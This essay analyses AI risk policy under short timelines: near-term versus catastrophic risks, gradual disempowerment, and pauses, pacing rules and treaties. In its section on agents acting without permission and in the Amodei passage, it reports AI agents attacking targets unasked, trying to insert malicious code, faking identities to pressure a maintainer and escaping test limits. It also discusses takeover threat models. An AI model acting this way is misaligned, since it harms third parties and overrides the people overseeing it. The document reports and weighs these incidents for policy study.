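Mowshowitz wrote in November that a plan is not good if it presumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it presumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. Few individual projects could avoid both faults, since a book cannot be ready in months and an emergency plan may be out of date in ten years. This standard makes more sense for a whole set of projects, which is also how Ord applies it. He wants governments and the safety community to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible period, while individuals specialise in whatever suits them.

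Ord compares the problem to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. These would take too long to help next year but could save the town later. If experts disagree about the date, the mayor would be misreading their disagreement by picking the most convenient one.

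Splitting the budget also makes the disagreement over dates less damaging. Suppose the funder in the invented example can do this, and that each project has diminishing returns, so half the money achieves about 71% of the effect. An even split is worth 1.3 points if the chance of late arrival is 30% and 2.2 points if it is 70%, more in both cases than putting everything into either project. The best split still depends on the forecast, with 55% of the money going to the quick project in the first case and 18% in the second, but a funder who is unsure which forecast is right need not abandon either project.

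Whether to move money towards preparing for early or late arrival depends on how others have divided theirs. In March 2026 Ord thought governments were doing too little about early arrival, and that people already working on AI safety might be neglecting projects that take five years or more. The November forecasts strengthen his point about governments and weaken his point about the safety community. They may not reverse the second point, because a long project with a large enough benefit can be worth starting even if it will probably finish too late.

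## Near-term and long-run risks when the long run may be close

Both hypothetical projects in the previous section lowered the risk of a catastrophe. Funders and governments also have to decide how much to spend on helping people whom AI is already harming. Researchers were arguing about this long before 2027 became a common forecast, and they often treated work on current harms and work on catastrophic risks as competing.

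### How the two camps formed

The fear that machines will escape human control is older than most AI research. Alan Turing wrote about it in 1950, and Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, wrote about it in 1960, as Kasirzadeh (2024) recounts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it into a systematic argument about superintelligence. As machine learning spread into medicine and policing, other researchers began documenting biased predictions and losses of privacy.

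*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes how researchers focused on near-term AI risks and those focused on long-term risks became hostile to each other. Some near-term researchers called fears of superintelligence an overblown distraction, and some long-term researchers thought their own problems were far more important than any others. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni dismissed the threat partly because experts in a survey did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed in his argument that superhuman AI would come soon.

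The dispute reached a much wider public with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), which has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They feared that companies were racing to build "digital minds" that nobody could reliably control, with far too little planning. They cited several works as evidence of the risks, including "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

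Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, rejected the letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they wrote that the letter steered the discussion towards imaginary minds and away from what companies were already doing. They listed worker exploitation, mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that talk of digital minds hid the responsibility of the people who build and deploy these systems. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

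Gebru and colleagues went too far in writing that the letter addressed none of these harms. The signatories had warned about propaganda and job losses, and had asked for companies to be liable for harm and for watermarks to identify synthetic media, a proposal that Gebru and colleagues endorsed. But the signatories left out exploited workers and stolen data, and people who thought those were the main problems had good reason to feel ignored.

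### Four differences behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that "near-term" and "long-term" each combine four separate choices. Researchers choose how advanced the AI they study is, how far ahead they look for its effects, how much uncertainty they accept, and how extreme the effects must be. Each choice is a matter of degree. The table applies all four to one present harm and to loss of control at two dates.

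| Dimension | Biased hiring software | Loss of control in 2060 | Loss of control in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the AI | Present level | Far beyond the present | Far beyond the present |
| Time of the impact | Now, perhaps with lasting effects | Decades away, then permanent | About a year away, then permanent |
| Certainty | Fairly high | Low | Low |
| Extremity | Serious for those affected | Possibly everyone | Possibly everyone |

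Moving the date from 2060 to 2027 greatly changes only one row. Better evidence might also raise the certainty, but an early forecast alone does not. Two people can therefore agree on what date a forecaster predicts but disagree about whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

The dimensions also reveal work that neither camp clearly treated as its own. Present AI systems could have effects that last for generations, for instance if biased decisions entrench inequality or people get used to having no privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such effects because they associated long-term impacts with very advanced AI.

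### What a 2027 date changes

If people could lose control of AI in 2027, the victims would be people alive today. People can want to prevent this without having special concern for future generations or accepting longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority. Gebru and colleagues had criticized the letter partly for its connection to longtermism.

Even a sceptical forecast implies a large expected loss of life. The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. With about 8.3 billion people in the world, this is an expected loss of at least 0.003 × 0.1 × 8.3 billion, or about 2.5 million lives, almost all of them people who have already been born.

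Concern about loss of control never strictly depended on concern for future generations, because most people alive today can expect to be alive in 2060. A 2027 date removes the argument that society can deal with its present problems first. Prunkl and Whittlestone noted in 2020 that this order makes sense if progress is slow, but that anyone who expects very fast progress within a few years has reason to prepare sooner. Ng's comparison also fails if AI companies are a year from building the technology in question.

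Experts asked about a period of only a few years choose both near-term and long-run concerns. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025–2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), with dangerous AI capabilities close behind (21.6%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading concern had only about twice the support expected by chance.

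### What people would still disagree about

The two camps would still disagree about probability. Paul Christiano estimates the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%, and many critics consider such a number meaningless. When a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic suggested on television that humanity might not exist in five years, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario. Marcus (2026) argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI carries many real risks and that constantly focusing on the end of the world has made matters worse.

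Part of this disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Stix and Maas (2021) suggest in *Bridging the Gap* that the camps tolerate different amounts of scientific uncertainty and set different thresholds for acting. The camps may also interpret the same result differently. When a model cheats on a test, one researcher may see a small-scale example of how a much more capable system could go wrong, while another may see an ordinary software fault. More data will not settle this disagreement unless the camps first agree on what the data would show.

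They would also disagree about whose harm counts. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that someone who gives priority to the worst-off may work on global fairness whatever they believe about advanced AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to wealthy people in the global North deciding that extinction is the most important risk, when misinformation was already doing damage in places such as Kenya before large language models. The objection makes it reasonable to ask who decides how much present harm to accept in order to reduce that risk. It does not show that the risk is unimportant, since an AI takeover would harm Kenyans too.

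Other critics distrust the source of the warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. AI companies may benefit from such warnings, but the warnings could still be right, and some of the people who give them, including Christiano, want a slowdown that would hardly benefit the companies.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

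The complaint about distraction has continued since the pause letter. Mills (2026) reports in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, thinks talk of doom overshadows AI's real risks. Britain's House of Lords has warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

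The complaint is right only if talk of extinction has some effect, such as more investment in AI or more influence for technology executives, and that effect draws effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and it may also have caused the rise in fears of extinction. More investment need not mean less work on bias. The complaint is stronger where executives use distant dangers to resist regulation, or where people talk only about AI that does not exist yet and play down current harms.

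The resource that the two kinds of work are supposed to be competing for also matters, as Krakovna (2018) pointed out in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* Newspapers can print more articles about AI when readers become interested, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hours.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how such narratives affect public concern. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not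 affect the results.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. Existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested.

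| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | February | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
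| Impact, 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only clearly significant one, whereas distraction would cause decreases. The fall in perceived impact in May looks like distraction, but it did not recur in June. The June result's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one in May. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

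These results are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about bias or job losses, at least immediately afterwards, but they don't show what years of such coverage would do. Many people in the control group had probably already heard warnings of extinction by 2024, which could hide an effect. More importantly, participants rated each risk separately and could give all of them top marks, which a legislature writing a budget cannot do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

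Institutions' record after the pause letter is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later concentrated on catastrophic risks. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. These examples show that support for work on present harms did not collapse, but nobody knows how much support there would have been without the warnings.

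Warnings of extinction may not be the best way to win support for preventing it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns based on these warnings have not kept people mobilised, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI in 2027 could therefore have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

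### Whether short timelines justify neglecting present harms

People who expect superintelligence soon might draw the opposite conclusion, that present harms no longer deserve much effort. Comparing the expected number of lives saved seems to support them, because the potential losses are so unequal. Suppose a programme to make medical AI safer would certainly save 100 lives, but the same money could instead slightly lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 830 million people, a tenth of humanity. Spending the money on preventing the catastrophe would save more lives in expectation if it cut that chance by more than one in 8.3 million.

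*Big bang, low bar* replies to the *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which left this comparison out. As the reply's title suggests, the larger a possible loss is, the lower the probability needed to take it seriously. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ignore loss of control over AI.

But nobody can measure a change of one in 8.3 million, or be sure that it is in the right direction, because a safety project might help companies build dangerous AI sooner. If a project has a 52% chance of lowering the risk and a 48% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is only 4% of what it would be if success were certain. It must then change the risk by about one in 330,000 to match the medical programme. That is still a small change, so the argument holds if there is modest doubt about the project's direction,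 but it fails if the project is as likely to do harm as good.

Short timelines are also a reason to avoid slow projects, but work on present harms need not be slow. Under the expected-value rule, a measure that stops voice-cloning fraud next month keeps all of next month's benefit even if superintelligence arrives in 2028. A ten-year study of how hiring software affects people's careers loses much more of its value. Most safety funders also could not spend all their money effectively before the end of 2027, so moving the fraud-prevention budget into AI safety would not reduce risk in proportion to the money moved.

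Another objection is moral. Victims of fraud or biased software are identifiable people, while the people a safety project would save are known only as a statistical estimate. People often give identifiable victims more weight than their number warrants, so being identifiable is a weak reason on its own to put them first. The objection is stronger when someone is responsible for the harm. A company that underpays workers to filter disturbing material wrongs them, and spending the savings on alignment research does not excuse it. Governments similarly have a duty to enforce the law for people living under it now, whatever they expect to happen in 2027.

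The size of the possible losses can therefore justify spending much of any additional money or time on preventing catastrophe, but it does not justify abandoning people AI is already harming, particularly where they can be helped quickly or where the same inspectors, courts and reporting systems would serve both purposes.

### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

If the same measures address both near-term and long-run risks, the two camps can support them without settling their argument. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) made the general case for this in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They argued that rules and collaborations that begin with present problems could affect how advanced AI turns out, and that researchers working on present problems could use the long-run camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

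Stix and Maas borrowed a more precise idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement". People use one when they cannot resolve a disagreement of principle in time but need to act on a practical question. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on what justified them. Stix and Maas proposed four areas where the AI camps might do the same:

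- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- limits on military AI
- protection of public debate from disinformation
- protection of citizens from surveillance and manipulation

People who prioritize near-term risks and those who prioritize long-run risks could vote for the same restrictions on surveillance, the former to protect people's privacy now and the latter to stop a future government from using AI to make its values permanent.

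As an example of the harm division can do, Stix and Maas point to nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between two prominent scientists in 2003 reduced the field's problems to a caricature. By contrast, experts who opposed anti-missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These are only a few cases chosen to illustrate the argument, and other Cold War factors also influenced arms control.

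Such agreements have limits that matter more when time is short. They can break down when a new question exposes the underlying disagreement, and they may end a debate that would have led to a better policy. They can also be too vague to change anything, as when everybody endorses "responsible AI". A law that requires a specific test before release avoids this vagueness, but the camps would still have to decide whether to test first for discrimination or for sabotage.

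The two sides' demands in the 2023 dispute could have formed the basis for an agreement. The Future of Life Institute wanted outside audits and liability, while Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. That October, the institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, called for three US policies to address both current and future harms. In 2026, the magazine Current Affairs similarly objected to private companies having so much power over the future, regardless of whether AI will cause extinction.

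### AI agents that acted without permission

Several incidents in 2026 were hard to classify as either near-term or long-run risks. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed incidents in which models escaped the limits of hacking tests, as Alspach (2026) notes in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*.

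For the maintainer, this was a near-term risk. An existing system had attempted an attack that would be familiar to anyone who deals with fraud or computer crime. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) treats such incidents as a problem for businesses, which need to limit what their agents can do and be able to recover from mistakes. But researchers on loss of control have also long worried about this behavior, in which an agent deceives people to complete a task in a way nobody approved.

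The incidents are only limited evidence about a takeover. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, and trying to insert bad code is very far from defeating every human institution. Gebru and colleagues would presumably add that people chose those conditions, so blaming a "rogue" agent understates their responsibility. But their carelessness doesn't make the behaviour irrelevant, because companies racing to automate research could be careless too. Either explanation supports giving agents narrower access, having someone check their actions, and having developers report what goes wrong.

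### Risks that build up slowly

A focus on 2027 could miss dangers that have no single date. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Each disruption might look like an ordinary near-term harm.

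Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. AI-driven cyberattacks then black out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments cannot coordinate because nobody trusts them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. With stronger institutions, the world might have recovered from the blackouts.

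Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues, citing COVID-19, that the modern world is far more connected. The pandemic showed how fast a crisis can spread, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since the connected world also developed vaccines and recovered. Kasirzadeh's scenario also depends on an enormous coordinated cyberattack, which might be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. The scenario is more convincing as a reason to count lost resilience among the effects of present harms than as a forecast of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the signatories of the pause letter also cited, similarly considers how existing AI could worsen dangers from other sources.

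Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a less dramatic danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence the economy and the state partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need their work. A café provides coffee because customers have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their labour. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose that source of influence, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

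This could happen while people are getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold while the share of income going to people fell from 90% to 18%, their total income would still double. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment is worse: AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford basic needs.

This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, because competition could still push owners to hand over more decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems is not enough, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If an emergency programme got the world through 2027 without an AI takeover, people might judge it a success even as this problem was beginning.

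The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly everything, which remains uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If firms adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, voters may have decades to notice their falling share of income and to tax or redistribute the gains. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the companies gaining economic power could use it to influence those voters and their governments. A fast takeoff would leave voters less time to respond.

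These dangers also require different institutions. For a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and emergency plans. Accumulative risk needs many regulators who watch their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do to find threats to the whole banking system. A government that took a 2027 timeline seriously might reasonably spend most of its new money on central controls. But most countries already have regulators for banking, medicine and electricity, and these could start sharing reports of AI failures while the government sets up the central controls.

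## Laws, pauses and treaties under a short timeline

In December 2026, a government that wanted central controls on AI before the end of 2027 had about thirteen months to put them in place. Most major technology laws and arms treaties have taken much longer. A measure's lead time is the time it takes to start lowering risk, including drafting, negotiation and the wait before the rules become enforceable.

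### How long laws and treaties take

The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive AI law so far. The table shows how long each part took or will take to apply.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 |
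| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, original date | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, postponed date | December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties for AI built into regulated products, postponed date | August 2028 | 87 |

A similar law that started now and moved at the same speed would apply to developers of general-purpose models from early 2031. The high-risk duties slipped partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

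The EU AI Act already gives Europe some power over the most capable models. Their developers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and the European Commission can fine them or order a model off the European market. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe. It would largely not apply to an American company that used a new model only for its own research, the use that matters most if AI automates research in 2027.

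Narrow laws can take effect faster. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Legislators introduced it in January 2025 and it took effect a year later. They had a head start because much of the debate had already taken place over a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

The time needed for a treaty varies even more. The United States and the Soviet Union opened talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in November 1981, and their treaty came into force six and a half years later, in June 1988. It let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile sites. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water came into force less than three months after the final talks opened. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and the final talks went quickly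 partly because they left out underground tests, which were hard to check from a distance. AI research is hard to check from a distance too, because a satellite photograph of a datacentre cannot show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model.

By the end of 2027, a government could use its existing powers, pass a narrow law, or make a simple deal with a rival. It probably could not pass a law as broad as the EU's AI Act or set up a new international inspectorate.

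### Pausing until the secrets are safe

Paul Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. He told Patel he fears that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. The American companies would then find it very hard to slow down, even if they could see their own models going wrong. He also doubts that the companies assess risk well enough to notice such problems in time.

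If AI progress has doubled in speed, Cotra's assumptions about the share that comes from algorithms imply that growth in training compute now supplies only a sixth to a quarter of it. If companies stopped improving their algorithms but kept buying chips, progress would then slow by 75–83%.

A company could start such a pause within days, but the pause would have to last until security was good enough, and nobody knows how long that would take. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, cites a 2024 RAND study for the view that AI companies are not on track to withstand a hostile state and would need help to do so. Much weaker attackers have already succeeded. Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a security start-up broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts.

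Enforcement is the biggest difficulty, because a pause that relied on trust would favour any company that cheated. Auditors can count chips, but a better algorithm may begin as an idea in a researcher's head, and the researcher cannot easily forget it.

The writer Scott Alexander argued against unilateral pauses, in which one company stops alone, in his post *Against SURA*. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. It can define the pause to fit its own teams, which is much quicker than negotiating a definition with rivals. Alexander's objection still partly holds, because a company that pauses for six months loses six months. But the loss is limited, and Irving doubts that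 companies would more readily promise to pause if others do. They would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether the others had paused, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

### Pacing inside the United States

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting within the United States. It presents its proposals as tentative, after less than a week of work, but they are much more specific than most. It proposes beginning with the simplest option, then moving to a harder one, either the second or the third.

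| Option | Rule | Preparation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies may use their computing power only to serve outside customers | Almost none | Companies could stockpile training data beforehand |
| Compute budget | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors inside each company | Gains most of its time early, when time is worth less |
| Older models only | AI may help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors who can tell when AI is doing research | The line between research and other work is blurred |
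| Risk limit | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government caps it | The most: competent, trusted assessors | Depends on judgments that companies or officials could distort |

The publication rule in the second option is meant to deter cheating that a regulator could not easily detect, since much safety research also makes models more capable. If a company has to publish the results, it gains little by using its safety allowance for capabilities, because it pays for the work and its competitors share the benefit. But the company may keep its best algorithms out of experiments that it must publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models it uses.

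The nine-month rule has more effect when progress is fast. If the pace doubles, a nine-month-old model is behind the frontier by as much as the field used to advance in eighteen months. People who doubt that AI will speed up research very much should therefore expect the rule to have little effect, which might make it easier to agree on. In December 2026 it would allow researchers to use Claude Opus 4.6 but not most of the year's later models. METR's pilot gives a rough idea of how much this would slow them down: people using Opus 4.6 needed 1.8 times as long as people using Claude Fable 5 to get the same result.

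The AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best system if a government can run it well, but its worked example still accepts about a 40% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The example supposes that going from an Automated Coder to TED-AI at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of takeover, which regulation could cut to about 40% without losing the lead to China. For three companies, the project translates this into a limit of roughly 1% per company per month, at which the combined risk reaches 40% after 17 months. If pacing stretched the period to 30 months, the total would be about 60%, and keeping it at 40% would require a limit nearer 0.6%.

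Two of the project's members, Dean and Larsen (2026), have since worked out how auditors might check a compute budget. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips. In their example, pacing cuts the share of compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. They concede that simple logging would not stop a company determined to cheat, but think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, it matters little under a 20% cap, but under the 5% left over in the second option above, a company could more than double its capabilities research without anyone noticing.

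The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a pause now with little preparation, though some options may need approval from Congress. All its members support aggressive pacing once AI reaches about the level of an Automated Coder. When they wrote the proposals, they disagreed about whether to begin it immediately, and their median dates for reaching that level ranged from 2027 to 2030.

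IFP, a Washington think tank, accepts that automated AI research could be dangerous, but objects that "pacing" is a vague term covering many possible policies and that delay would postpone the benefits of better AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which comes from the same analysts, concentrates on preparation, partly because unprepared governments may respond to a public backlash with a crude measure such as a broad ban on new datacentres.

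### AI 2040 and a deal with China

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, this time as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", rather than one. The slowdown is meant to reduce mass unemployment and the concentration of power as well as the risk of losing control. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy would still grow extremely fast.

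To verify the agreement, the two governments would need to convert chips so that they could run existing models but not train new ones, and make all AI research public. Unused computing power would still pile up, and whoever broke the agreement first could use it for a very fast takeoff. The scenario proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy the chips that is meant to make breaking the agreement pointless.

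The plan's greatest weakness under a 2027 forecast is its timing. In the scenario, as SmarterX summarises it, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and candidates argue over rival plans in the 2028 election. The two governments make their deal only in 2029, so a Superhuman AI Researcher that arrived in 2027 would come two years before it. Lifland and colleagues seem to recognise this problem. When they moved their forecast in November, they called for an industry-wide pause first, with the international agreement to follow.

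Other proposals borrow from nuclear policy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an international agency to certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join, though a weaker one for countries that can make their own chips. Governments would also have to set up the agency before it could certify any country.

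China may have little reason to accept a slowdown while it is behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten to hold China back unless both countries agree to slow down. A threat can get a government to negotiate sooner than persuasion would, but it can also make that government less willing to let in the foreign inspectors the agreement would depend on.

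### Whether a pause gives China the lead

Without a deal, the United States could still slow down alone for a limited time. The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. On that estimate, the United States could pause for about a year, but only once, because the pause would use up its lead.

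Parrack thinks the number of months matters less than the supply of chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. An American company could therefore use a smaller share of its computing power for research and still keep up.

These figures allow a rough check on the pacing proposals. If the Chinese company does not slow down and spends 66% of its computing power on capabilities, the unpaced share in Dean and Larsen's example, the American company can match it with 19% of its own. The American company would therefore lose almost none of its lead under a 20% cap. Under a 5% cap, it would have only about a quarter of its rival's research compute. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, which is roughly what Parrack assumes,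 the American company would move half as fast as its rival. A lead that China could close in a year during a complete American halt would then last about two years. The American company could therefore sustain the strictest version of pacing for a while but not indefinitely. This calculation assumes that China cannot buy or make many more chips.

Theft further weakens the case for racing. If Chinese agents can copy a model's weights soon after an American company trains it, going faster mostly speeds up both countries. Harjas therefore argues that the United States should not let its companies push the frontier until they are secure. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing capabilities while improving security quickly could even give America a larger lead when it reaches superhuman AI. This works only if companies use the time to improve their security, and a pause alone gives them less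 commercial reason to do so.

### The case for waiting

Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. He doubts that a software loop would run for long, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If he is right, a pause in 2027 would come thirteen years before full automation. It would delay useful products and use up the American lead, and the models that researchers studied during the pause might have little in common with the dangerous ones.

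Dario Amodei once held a similar view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning powerful ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

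Amodei's argument is a reply to the claim that a pause would teach researchers nothing, but not to Erdil's doubt about the forecast. Even with that doubt, Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. Someone who accepts that figure could reasonably oppose a pause today and still support the work that would make one possible next year, such as placing auditors in companies and testing how to measure computing power. Preparation also takes time, and a government that waits for certainty before starting may have only the crudest option left.

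In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep advanced AI in a few hands, because these are hard to enforce and create single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient through stronger defences against cyberattacks and other misuse, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better evidence for regulators. California's law covered both incident reports and whistleblowers within a year, but securing thousands of hospitals and power stations takes far longer.

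Resilience helps most when each harm is small enough for a society to survive and learn from. A takeover by superintelligence would leave no chance to try again, so someone who expects one in 2028 cannot rely on resilience alone. For someone who expects AI to spread slowly, though, resilience measures, unlike a pause, are useful in almost any outcome.

### What companies have promised

The broadest commitment so far is an accord that President Trump and six AI firms signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,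 2026) summarizes its terms more critically: press ahead, project optimism "and police yourselves".

Anthropic has gone further on its own. In September it committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access to the company, much like an employee's, and it has since begun working with them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. These steps don't commit Anthropic to slowing down, but they make such a commitment easier to check.

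In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects to leaving such decisions to the companies at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition while preparing to sell shares to the public. The study of Anthropic's acceleration illustrates the difficulty of relying on the companies, because METR could not publish the evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

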